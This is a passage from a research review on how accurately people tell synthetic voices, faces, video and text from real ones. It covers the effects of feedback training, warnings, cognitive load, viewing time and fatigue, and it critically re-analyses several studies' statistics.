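Listeners can give reasons for their judgments and still be wrong. Mai and colleagues found that people mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether their answers were right or wrong. English listeners mentioned breathing more often, while Mandarin listeners mentioned cadence and fluency. In the University of Florida's *Listen carefully* (2024), 1,200 people reached 73% accuracy but were often misled by British accents and background noise.

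Hesitations are a particularly risky cue. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote "uh" and "um" into four scam-call scripts and had both people and synthetic voices read them. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. The paper reports a d′ near 0, but 37.5% accuracy on an even mix of human and synthetic voices corresponds to a d′ of about −0.6, which would mean that listeners heard a difference and interpreted it backwards. One possible reason is that people sound stilted when they read a written "um" aloud.

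Current voice clones are easiest to recognise by the incidental sounds they lack. In Barrington and colleagues' study, every listener correctly judged six recordings, all of them genuine and five of them unscripted. These recordings contained mouth clicks, hesitations and audible background noise. Such sounds may help people recognise a genuine speaker, but their absence proves little, because a person reading a prepared text can also sound clean and fluent. An odd pace is the best supported of the other signs of a fake, but the evidence comes only from comparing the strategies of good and poor listeners.

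Blind and low-vision listeners were only about 50–60% accurate in the review's two studies of them, even though many blind people hear synthetic speech every day through screen readers. Han, Mitra and Billah (2024) found in *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio* that blind and sighted listeners both relied on accents, inflection, breathing and emotion. Both groups also outperformed the study's classifiers, though this did not require high accuracy.

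Practice improves detection when people learn whether their answers were right. Players in the 2021 game improved from 67% in their first ten rounds to about 80%, then stopped improving. In 2026, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, though some of that gain may reflect better players staying longer. Mai and colleagues' participants, who received no feedback, did not improve over 20 clips, and replaying a clip did not help.

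Some evidence suggests that people hear differences between real and synthetic speech but cannot use them to tell the two apart. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices without improving their judgments. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 people marked the parts of a clip that they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on entirely synthetic speech and were overconfident, but they still rated the sound quality of real and synthetic clips differently.

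### Why published results range from 16% to above 80%

Some of the lowest figures are hit rates, and some of the highest come from pairs or from players who had practised with feedback.

| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alali and Theodorakopoulos | 16% | Partly fake clips identified, with three possible answers |
| Barnekow and colleagues | 37% | Clones of a familiar professor identified |
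| Bhatti and colleagues | 37.5% | Accuracy on 16 scam-call clips |
| Watson and colleagues | 42% | Students' accuracy on eight clips |
| Lavan and colleagues | 52% | Accuracy on clones and human voices |
| Barrington and colleagues | 64% | Accuracy on clones and human voices |
| Mai and colleagues | 70% | Accuracy on single clips |
| Müller and colleagues | 73% or 80% | Accuracy over all rounds, or after practice |
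| Mai and colleagues | 86% | Fakes picked from matched pairs |

The first two results are hit rates, so on their own they do not show whether listeners did better than guessing.

The overall accuracies from Watson and from Bhatti depend on a handful of clips. With eight clips, one that misleads everyone lowers the average by 12.5 points, however many people listen. The 2021 game's software played clips from the hardest generators more often, so its overall accuracy was lower than an even selection would have produced.

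## Experiments with moving pictures, with and without sound

A video lets viewers check a face and a setting as well as a voice, but the face alone does not help much. People usually score close to chance when judging whether still images of faces are real, and they rate fakes from some generators as more real than actual photographs.

### Still faces

The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes a study in which 126 adults aged 18 to 89 rated how real 80 faces looked, half of them AI-generated. Younger and older adults both rated the generated faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in older adults.

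Psychologists call this AI hyperrealism. Miller (2023) links it to how generators such as StyleGAN2 learn. They pick up what is typical of their training photographs and may exaggerate it in the faces they produce. An average-looking face seems familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for a sign that the face is human.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to read these signs correctly. Yildirim (2026) describes the procedure in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. After sorting faces into real and AI-generated, 45 participants completed six blocks of 96 tasks, in which they learned whether each face was real and rated its symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. When they sorted faces again, their average accuracy had "nearly doubled", and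 the best participants were almost perfect.

The group's average accuracy must have started well below chance, because nearly doubling from 50% would have brought it close to 100%, and only the best participants scored that high. If it started at about a third, reversing every answer would have raised it to two thirds, so much of the training may have corrected how people interpreted a difference they could already see. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports a gain of "nearly 30 per cent" in a replication that took less than an hour, which fits this explanation if it means percentage points. If the figures count only generated faces, though, some of the gain could come from people being more willing to answer "fake".

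The fakes were all faces generated by StyleGAN. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, the researchers still have to find out whether the training works on fakes from other generators, and they want to make its benefits last. They have not tried it on video or audio.

People also struggle with images from newer systems. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults identify about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found 54% accuracy among 165 people judging photographs and Midjourney pictures of men and women. But Guo and colleagues found that images from some newer generators were easier to detect because the faces looked too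 polished. The results may differ partly because Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic image.

### What motion and sound add

Each frame of a video contains the same kind of evidence as a photograph, and the changes between frames add more. Eyes should blink naturally, teeth should keep their shape, and the edge of a swapped face should stay in place when the head turns. Generators were still making mistakes of this kind in early 2025, when Pasternak and colleagues had to discard clips with flicker, unstable features, distorted mouth interiors and visible edges around the face while preparing their fakes. But a flicker lasts a fraction of a second, so viewers have less time to notice it than a flaw in a photograph, which they can study for as long as they like.

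Detection also depends on how much of the footage is authentic. Participants detected 88.6% of clips with a swapped face and 81.5% of clips with altered lip movements. Lip synchronisation changes less of the picture, so there are fewer places for mistakes to appear.

Sound lets viewers judge the voice and check whether it fits the lips. Comparing the study's profoundly deaf participants with its hearing participants gives a rough test of how much sound helps when only the picture is fake. Deaf participants caught 86.8% of these clips, about as many as hearing participants did, but they rejected genuine clips three times as often. This gives them a d′ of about 1.6, compared with 2.3 for hearing participants.

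Sound therefore seems to help people recognise genuine video. A voice that fits the face gives viewers a reason to accept a clip that might otherwise look slightly odd. The comparison is limited because the deaf group had only 17 people and the clips had no captions, so this group may have missed the speaker's words as well as the sound of the voice.

### What viewers say they noticed

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh showed 195 participants, aged 21 to 40, two real videos and two deepfakes of public figures each, drawn from a set of 20. For each video, participants judged whether it was real or fake, rated their confidence and then ticked the cues they had used on a checklist.

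Participants were right in 308 of 390 judgments of real videos (79%) and 282 of 390 judgments of deepfakes (72%), which gives a d′ of 1.4. Their confidence was almost identical for the two, at 3.57 and 3.56 out of 5.

Chen and Goh conclude that people were worse calibrated on deepfakes, because the average calibration error per person was 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real videos. Each person judged only two clips of each kind, so this measure is mostly noise. Someone who is rightly 75% sure about both clips would still have an average error of about 0.28, because two answers can only be 0%, 50% or 100% correct. When the researchers pooled all the answers, the errors were 0.14 for deepfakes and 0.13 for real videos.

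#### Visual, sound and knowledge cues

The checklist had visual cues such as facial appearance, sound cues such as vocal tone, and knowledge cues such as familiarity with the person. Some groups are tiny. For example, participants ticked only visual cues for 6 deepfakes and 8 real videos, and only sound cues for 2 deepfakes and 9 real videos. Combining groups that differ only in whether participants also ticked a knowledge cue gives a clearer picture.

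| Cues ticked | Deepfakes judged fake | Real videos judged fake | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual but not sound | 43 of 45 | 16 of 26 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Sound but not visual | 8 of 12 | 6 of 34 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Both visual and sound | 224 of 321 | 56 of 312 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 7 of 12 | 4 of 18 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

People who cited only what they saw caught nearly all the deepfakes but also judged most of the real videos to be fake. Their sensitivity was about the same as that of people who cited only what they heard. The groups differed mainly in how readily they answered "fake". Participants ticked the cues after giving a verdict, so those who answered "fake" may have looked for a visual fault to justify it, while those who answered "real" may have remembered a natural voice. This explanation is tentative because three of the four rows contain fewer than 50 judgments of either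 kind.

#### A problem with the figures for single cues

Chen and Goh also report accuracy for each of nine cues, including 84% for facial appearance on deepfakes and 81% for vocal cues on real videos. They conclude that visual appearance helps people spot deepfakes and that vocal cues help them recognise real videos.

The published accuracies appear to show how often participants ticked each cue, not how often they were right. Participants ticked facial appearance for 327 of the 390 deepfakes (84%) and vocal cues for 314 of the 390 real videos (81%). All 18 published accuracies match the share of videos for which participants ticked the cue. Some of them also cannot be accuracies. If participants who ticked the background had judged 55% of their 214 real videos correctly, they would have given 118 correct answers. The other 190 correct answers would then have to come from only 176 videos.

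The figures still show which cues people said they used. Participants cited facial appearance (84% against 78%) and intuition (70% against 59%) more often for deepfakes than for real videos, and the voice more often for real videos (81% against 69%). Whether any of these cues improved accuracy is unknown.

The study's evidence about cues has two other limitations. The speakers were public figures in clips from YouTube and similar sites, so some participants may have recognised a clip or known that the person would never say such a thing. Participants ticked all three kinds of cue for 80% of deepfakes and 75% of real videos, so the checklist may have prompted them to claim cues they had not used. Pasternak and colleagues asked for explanations without a checklist and found that the match between sound and lips was a common and reliable reason.

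### Written advice and eye movements

In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) found that telling people what to look for made little difference to their accuracy. They showed 454 people 20 ten-second clips of ordinary people talking, half of them deepfakes from a 2020 collection. Half of the participants first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin looks too smooth or the facial hair looks natural. Accuracy was 61% with the tips and 60% without.

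Some participants had shared tips in the comments where the researchers advertised the study, which could have hidden an effect. In *Spotting fakes*, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 391 people recruited in other ways. Accuracy was 60% with the tips and 61% without. Across both experiments, the average gain was about half a percentage point (95% interval roughly −1.3 to 2.4 points). The tips may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

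The tips did change what people reported doing.

| Strategy reported | With tips | Without tips |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, texture, colour and similar visual details | 43.4% | 28.7% |
| Eye movement, including blinking | 21.1% | 9.6% |
| Skin in general | 15.7% | 1.1% |
| Body movement | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Voice | 0.6% | 10.7% |
| Gut feeling | 0.6% | 10.1% |

Holmes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people followed the advice and that the advice was not useful. But the researchers asked the two groups different questions. They asked people without tips what strategies they had used, and people with tips which tips had helped them most and then what else they had done. Asking which tips helped most encourages people to name one, so the tips probably changed behaviour less than the table suggests.

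Even so, mentions of voice nearly disappeared among people who received the advice, which concerned the picture. This probably did little harm here, because these deepfakes mainly altered faces. The same advice could be harmful if a scammer put a cloned voice over authentic footage.

In a second study, 32 people wore glasses that tracked their gaze while they judged whether ten videos were real or fake. They had first practised on five other videos, with feedback on their answers. They judged 65% of the ten videos correctly. On average they fixed their gaze on the eyes about 11 times per clip, the mouth 6 times and the body fewer than twice. Their gaze was similar for real and fake clips, and for clips they judged correctly and incorrectly.

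None of these 32 people received the tips, so the study did not test whether advice changes where people look. It was also too small to rule out a link between gaze and accuracy, because only a correlation stronger than about 0.35 would be statistically significant in a sample this size. People who looked more at the body did somewhat worse, but the correlation of −0.34 fell just short of that threshold. Fixation counts also don't measure what viewers notice, which can differ even when they look at the same mouth.

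Holmes and colleagues suggest directing people's attention to the edge of the face and to mismatches between the face and body. This might work for face swaps, but a fully generated person has no join between an original body and a new face. The face training by Dawel and colleagues used hundreds of labelled examples instead of a list of faults, which may be partly why it succeeded.

### Fully generated video

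Most of the deepfakes in these studies were made by altering authentic footage. Systems such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both from 2025, can generate a whole scene, including sound, from a written description.

#### Without sound

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and natural environments. Half were real, and the rest came from three techniques, with six clips for each. Veo 3 generated scenes from text, LTX Video animated still images, and Wan VACE extended real footage beyond the edges of its frame. Because each technique used a different generator, differences between techniques may be due to generator quality.

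*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, with fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The researchers matched each fake with a real clip on the same topic, and each participant judged nine fakes and nine real clips on different topics. The table also includes the silent clips of people speaking in public that Shykula and colleagues tested.

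| Test | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 from text | 43% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Wan VACE extensions | 49% | 64% | 0.3 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, LTX Video animations | 79% | 64% | 1.2 |
| Xue and colleagues, three generators | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.7 |
| Shykula and colleagues, seven generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |

The Veo 3 result in the first row is based on only six clips, which the researchers chose as the best of several attempts. Xue and colleagues also screened their clips for realism, so neither study measures how convincing a typical clip is.

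Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tended to assume that clips were synthetic, but their overall figures don't support this. Viewers caught 57% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 36% of the real clips, so they answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time. The conclusion does hold for nature scenes, where viewers judged only about 48% of the real footage to be real, compared with 57% of Veo 3 clips overall. This resembles the hyperrealism of still faces, although the comparison is between different scenes.

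#### Whether poor judges are overconfident

On average, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues expected to get 62% right and scored 62.5%. But the lowest-scoring quarter were right only 45% of the time and still felt 62% sure of their answers, while the highest-scoring quarter were right 82% of the time and felt 67% sure. The researchers describe the least able people as the most overconfident.

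Luck can produce the same pattern. With 18 clips each, the scores of equally able people would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7, so about two thirds of the variance in scores could be chance. On a new set of clips, the lowest-scoring quarter would probably score about 57% and the highest about 68%, much closer to their stated confidence. The weaker judges may still be overconfident, but by about 5 points instead of 17.

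#### With generated sound

Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues both muted their clips, which removed evidence that might have helped. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), people rated clips that Sora 2 and Veo 3 had generated from 300 prompts. For how well the sound matched the movement, Sora 2 averaged 3.41 and Veo 3 averaged 3.60. Both scored much higher for how well the picture matched the prompt, at 4.73 and 4.45. Raters noticed speech without lip movement and typing sounds without moving hands. They were rating quality, not judging whether clips were real, so the scores show only that viewers could notice a mismatch when they looked for one.

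*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a detection test with generated sound. It used ASMR videos, which are close-up recordings of soothing sounds such as tapping, cutting and whispering. Ten people, including some video generation researchers, judged whether clips were real or generated, with sound when available. They were right 87.5% of the time on average, and 81% on the test with Veo 3.1 Fast.

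These figures probably overstate how well ordinary viewers would do. The panel was small and partly expert, and if some generators produced only silent clips, the missing sound would have made those clips easy to spot. The paper also describes equal numbers of real and generated clips, but reports an F1 score of 64% for Veo 3.1 Fast. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, and on an even mix, 81% accuracy implies an F1 of at least 77%. Either one of the figures is wrong or fewer than half of the clips were fake, in which case always answering "real" could score well above 50%.

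#### Whether video is still easier to judge

Viewers are about 60% to 64% accurate on silent generated video, compared with 54% on recent still images. These figures come from separate studies with different subjects, so motion may not be the cause of the difference. The difference is also smaller than the 12-point gain from sound in the 2023 experiment on presidential speeches.

It is unclear whether generated sound still provides that gain. The mismatches in *Omni-Judge* suggest it could for Sora 2 and Veo 3, at least when viewers can see where a sound should come from. However, raters also found that Sora 2 sometimes adds a narrator and Veo 3 often adds background music, and viewers have no visible lips or hands to compare with these sounds. Researchers could measure the gain by showing one group generated clips with their soundtracks and another group the same clips without them, mixed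 with real clips under the same two conditions.

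## Experiments on attention, mental load and viewing conditions

In most detection experiments, participants only judge clips. In ordinary life, people see fakes while they scroll, answer messages or half-listen to the news. Psychologists study divided attention with the dual-task method. Participants do the main task alone, then they or a similar group do it along with a second task, such as counting digits. The drop in performance shows the effect of the added cognitive load, the demand that tasks place on working memory and attention. Researchers score the second task too, because someone who ignores the digits is not under the added load.

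Mental load could hurt detection by reducing the evidence people take in. A viewer reading a digit may miss a flicker along the jaw, which would lower d′. Load could instead shift the criterion, if busy viewers assume by default that things are real. It could also make no difference, if the second task doesn't use the mental resources people need to notice a strange face or voice.

### Silent video under four harder conditions

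Josephs and colleagues tested all this on silent 12-second clips of single faces. Their baseline was a comfortable test in which half the clips were fake, viewers had no time limit, and they learned after each clip whether they had been right. Each of four other groups faced one change:

- **Digit counting.** Nine digits appeared on the video, one every 0.45 seconds. Viewers judged the clip and then reported how many digits were odd.
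- **Two-second clips.** The typical viewer at baseline answered after 2.8 seconds, so this limit was only moderately tight.
- **Degraded video.** The researchers compressed the clips until they looked blurred and jagged.
- **Rare fakes.** Only 20% of the clips were fake.

| Condition | Fakes caught | Real clips judged fake | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy on an even mix | Majority verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
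| Baseline | 73.3% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 73% | 84% |
| Digit counting | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 68% | 80% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 | 69% | 82% |
| Degraded video | 65.5% | 40% | 0.65 | −0.08 | 63% | 72% |
| Rare fakes | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 | 69% | 82% |

The accuracy column is calculated from the hit and false alarm rates. The d′ of 0.65 for degraded video is calculated from the same rates, because the published value of 4.57 is a misprint.

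Josephs and colleagues report 180 people per condition, but only about 90 seem to have judged these clips. Each person saw 100 of the 600 clips, and the plan was for 15 people to see each clip, which requires 90 people. The statistical tests are also consistent with groups of about 90. The other 90 or so people in each condition probably saw versions of the fakes with exaggerated faults.

Digit counting lowered d′ by a fifth but did not change the criterion, as one would expect if distracted viewers took in less evidence. Two-second clips lowered d′ by about as much and also made viewers slightly more reluctant to answer "fake".

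It is hard to tell how much of the loss in the digit condition came from mental load, because the digits appeared on the video itself and drew viewers' eyes away from the face. These viewers also judged only 50 clips, because the task was tiring, so they had half as much feedback to learn from.

Compression reduced d′ the most, by half. Many of the extra mistakes were on real clips, perhaps because blur and jagged edges look like the faults viewers were searching for. Still images also become harder to judge as copy quality falls. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people felt somewhat or very certain about 51.8% of original images, 38.3% of images after transmission and 22.7% of re-digitised ones.

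### What rare fakes do to the criterion

When only 20% of clips were fake, the share of fakes that viewers detected fell by 18 percentage points. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly, so most of the drop came from a stricter criterion for calling a clip fake.

Some of this shift is sensible. If a share p of the clips is fake, a judge who wants as many right answers as possible should set the criterion at

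c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When 20% of items are fake and d′ is 1.19, the criterion that maximizes accuracy is 1.17, but viewers shifted theirs only to 0.48. A judge at 1.17 would have been right 83% of the time, against 78% for the viewers, but would have caught only 28% of the fakes. So a judge who aims for accuracy will miss most fakes when they are rare, which is a poor policy if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Even with the viewers' stricter criterion, only 46% of their "fake" verdicts were correct.

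This adjustment probably depended on the feedback after every clip. Groh and colleagues also varied the share of fakes but gave no feedback, and their participants did not adjust in this way.

Prevalence also affects identity checks, where people compare a face with a photo on a document. In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches. The study's first experiment also used a 20% rate, but the paper estimates that fewer than 1% of real passengers present a fake ID, so errors at a real checkpoint could be much more common.

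A rough extrapolation suggests the same for deepfakes. Viewers in the 20% condition moved about 40% of the way to the accuracy-maximising criterion. If they did the same when 1% of clips were fake, they would catch about 16% of the fakes. Nobody has tested this, and people may not keep adjusting in proportion.

### Whether majority verdicts hold up

Josephs and colleagues also found that the majority verdict on each clip was right 84% of the time at baseline. If 15 viewers had made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would have been right about 97% of the time, so some clips must have fooled most of the people who saw them.

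The study concludes that majority verdicts withstand poor viewing conditions better than individual ones. The table only partly supports this, because majorities mostly started from a higher accuracy and then lost about as much as individuals. Digit counting lowered accuracy by about 4 points for both, and compression lowered it by 10 points for individuals and 12 for majorities. Majorities lost less than individuals with two-second clips. The 82% for rare fakes is difficult to interpret, because if four fifths of those clips were real, always answering "real" would have scored 80%.

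### Cloned newsreaders and a light memory task

In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues describe what they believe is the first experiment on cognitive load and cloned voices. They had in mind disinformation in which someone lays a newsreader's cloned voice over ordinary news footage.

Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 36 listened through laptop speakers to four well-known newsreaders, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC. Half of the 48 clips were genuine, and the rest were clones speaking the same sentences. The researchers made the clones with the open-source system TorToise, using at least an hour of each person's speech, and removed audible faults by hand. Participants heard a genuine sample of each voice before they started.

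Each person judged 24 clips with nothing else to do and 24 while watching digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. The order of the two conditions varied between people. Accuracy was 68% without the digit task and 66% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, straight after the first, the same people judged eight news videos, four of which had cloned narration. The footage illustrated the story and never showed the newsreader, so it gave no clue about whether the voice was cloned. Accuracy was 75%, significantly higher than in either condition of the first experiment.

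Gohsen and colleagues offer three explanations for these results.

#### The memory task was too easy

The digit task plausibly added little mental load. Only 11 of the 30 participants found judging voices easier without the digits, while 13 found the two conditions equally hard and 6 found it easier with the digits. The task also requires people to remember only one digit at a time.

The researchers argue against this explanation by pointing out that people who did better on the digits tended to do worse on the voices, as if the two tasks shared a limited capacity. But the correlation was only −0.19, and one that size would often arise by chance with 30 people.

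#### A second stimulus helps people concentrate

Gohsen and colleagues suggest that footage might help people focus, as background music does for some. The digits did not raise average accuracy, so this explanation would have to apply to footage but not to digits.

The order of the experiments is a simpler explanation. Participants always saw the videos last, after judging 48 clips of the same four voices from the same generator. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in their first 24 clips to 68% in their second 24. That rise could be chance, but another like it would bring accuracy to 71% even if the footage didn't help. The remaining 4 points are within the margin of error, since each person judged only eight videos. The videos also used different recordings, which may have been easier. Playing the same recordings with and without footage, in random order, would show whether the footage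 helps.

#### Remembering digits and hearing a clone use different resources

The lack of interference from the digit task is equally consistent with two explanations, that listening for a fake voice hardly uses working memory or that the digit task was too easy. Researchers could separate them with a much harder memory task in two versions, one with spoken digits and one with digits on a screen. If only the spoken digits impaired detection, the interference would come from the two tasks competing for hearing.

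The digits may have affected some people more than others. The standard deviation of individual accuracy on clones rose from 17 to 24 points, while on genuine voices it fell from 19 to 14. Thirty people are too few to show whether this is a pattern or noise.

### Why both load results can be right

The two studies differ in what people judged and how hard the second task was. Josephs and colleagues' viewers had to keep a running count of odd digits that appeared nearly twice as fast as the digits in Gohsen and colleagues' study. The viewers also needed their eyes for both the digits and the fake, while Gohsen and colleagues' listeners could watch the digits and listen to the voice.

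The results of the two experiments also overlap statistically. Digit counting lowered viewers' accuracy by about 4 points. For listeners, the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way based on the spread of scores, so a 4-point loss is well within the range. The listening experiment therefore suggests that a light visual task probably does not cause a large loss in voice detection, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

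Measuring mental load has so far been no more informative than imposing it. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* reports no clear difference in viewers' brain activity or eye movements between real and deepfake silent videos, although both differed from videos of lookalikes.

#### Channels with no load experiment

There appear to be no dual-task experiments on text, still images, video with sound, or live phone calls, in which the listener has to think of replies while judging the voice.

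Video with sound is the most important gap in this research, because attentive viewers often find fakes easiest to detect there. Some of that advantage may come from checking the voice against the lips, which requires watching and listening at once. With the presidential speeches in 2023, viewers did 5 to 7 points better than the picture and voice as separate clues predicted. A distraction that stopped viewers from making this check could therefore lower their scores by as much, in addition to any effect on their use of the separate clues. Gohsen and colleagues' videos cannot test this because no lips are visible in them.

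Scrolling is also untested as a cause of missed fakes. Josephs and colleagues suspect that the moving page hides flaws in how a face moves. *Collab* (2026) used a simulated feed modelled on X, but it was testing a tool for annotating suspicious videos, and half of its 240 videos were fake. Gohsen and colleagues plan to add a feed to a later study.

### Time to look or read

The best evidence on viewing time comes from a study of still images, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), which randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. People were 72% accurate on both real and AI-generated images after one second and 77% after five. Accuracy on real images then levelled off, but accuracy on AI-generated images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty.

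Longer viewing helped people with the hardest fakes. They did worse than chance on 43% of the AI-generated images after one second and on 17% after twenty seconds. Unlimited time did not reduce that share further.

People still get much of the information they use from a first look. Ivory and colleagues suggest that longer exposure may not help much. They showed faces for 2.75 seconds and played voices only once, and participants did better than chance on both. The image experiment partly supports their suggestion, because accuracy was already 72% after one second and rose by at most 10 percentage points with 19 more seconds of viewing.

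People who read very quickly are poor at detecting synthetic text. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people whether fragments of news came from a person or a machine. People were right 47.8% of the time when they answered within 34 seconds and 56.4% when they took longer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges who spent under 10.6 seconds on a pair of texts chose between them almost at random, while slower readers tended to choose one group of writers.

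These readers chose their own speed. Those who took longer may have cared more or had longer texts with more evidence, so making fast readers slow down might not help them as much. An experiment that limits reading time, as the image study limited viewing time, would show how much of the difference is due to time itself.

Time pressure can also make people rely more on a machine's advice. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment that took pairs of faces off the screen after a set time, while a simulated recognition system that was sometimes wrong offered its own verdict.

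### Long sessions

Fatigue ought to matter to anyone who reviews content for a living, but the evidence is thin and inconsistent.

Loth and colleagues found that people's accuracy at telling false news from true fell from 71.2% on their first ten items to 60.9% on items 21 to 30, while their accuracy at telling machine writing from human writing stayed at about 56%. They call this "asymmetric cognitive fatigue" and suggest that judging whether a story is true takes more effort than judging whether a person or a machine wrote it.

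The decline may instead reflect which participants continued. The 504 participants made 2,438 judgments, or about five each, so only a small minority can have reached item 21, and they may have been worse at spotting false news from the start. Loth and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say that a proper analysis would have to account for dropout.

A second paper from the same platform, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reports a different pattern. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". The paper's figures for session length are inconsistent, because if 1,054 people judged at least five items each, they would have made more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318. The two papers also share a deposited dataset, so they should not count as independent evidence of fatigue.

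Other studies found no decline:

- In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, the share of judges who picked the text from the control group of writers as human was 45.9% early in the session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end. This shows that judges' preferences were steady, which is not the same as steady accuracy.
- In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), 20 people learned their score halfway through. Thirteen were more accurate in the second half, which could be chance, and all 20 were faster. The researchers put the speed down to fatigue, but practice would also make people faster.

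All of these sessions were much shorter than a working day, and it is still unknown how accuracy changes over hours of reviewing when fakes are rare and reviewers get no feedback.

### Warnings and priming

Researchers have tested what happens when nobody mentions fakes, when a warning is general and when it concerns one particular clip.

#### Warnings that fakes exist

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British participants five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Of those who saw only authentic clips, 34.1% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw a well-made deepfake among the five without any warning.

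A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, but nearly half chose more than one clip, so their answers could not count as correct. Of those who chose a single clip, about four in ten were right, twice the 20% expected from guessing. Warned viewers had some idea which clip was fake, but many also became suspicious of genuine ones.

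General warnings seem to have the same effect more widely. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two survey experiments on warning voters about the technology. According to Lewis and colleagues, the warning made people disbelieve political videos, both real and fake. In signal detection terms, it lowered the criterion but did not improve d′.

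#### Warnings about one particular clip

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, directly compared the two kinds of warning. Participants watched a video in which a secretly filmed official admits to taking a bribe. The video was either genuine footage of an actor or a face swap. They then rated how sure they were that it was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely).

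| Warning before the video | Rating of the face swap | Rating of the genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| "This video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" | 1.88 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, viewers rated the face swap and the genuine video almost the same. A general warning made no significant difference to either rating. A specific warning made viewers much more suspicious of the face swap, and also of the genuine video, to which it did not apply. The gap between the two ratings widened, so the specific warning may have prompted people to look harder, but each group had fewer than 40 people.

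A specific label mostly gives people someone else's verdict, and it misleads them when that verdict is wrong. In a later experiment with a different genuine video, a false label hardly changed the rating, so people do not always believe such labels.

Accepting the label did not stop people from using the video as evidence. Rating the official's guilt on a similar scale, viewers of the face swap averaged 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with the specific warning, while people who saw a version with the confession drowned out averaged −0.29. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the story was fictional, so some participants may have thought they were supposed to treat the video as part of the plot.

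Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same partial effect with 1,250 British participants and a synthetic witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Participants rated the British-accented version as more likely to be fake, possibly because listeners notice small oddities more easily in an accent they know well.

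#### Priming people with instructions

Researchers have also tried to prepare people by teaching them about fakes just before a test. In *Information priming for resilience*, Liu and Ho (2026) gave 28 students a news article about deepfakes, written detection strategies or an introductory video, then tested them on articles, images and videos. They conclude that the introductory video worked better than the written strategies, particularly for judging videos. But they report response times and participants' comments but not each group's accuracy, and faster answers are not necessarily more accurate.

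The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their judgments. The instruction also changed their eye movements, and its effect on them was more consistent than the effect of whether the face was real or synthetic.

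## Tests of automatic classifiers in each channel and across channels

Classifiers can measure things that people cannot perceive, such as the probability of each word in a text or the relation between neighbouring pixels. Developers train most of them by adjusting a neural network until its scores separate items labelled as real from items labelled as synthetic.

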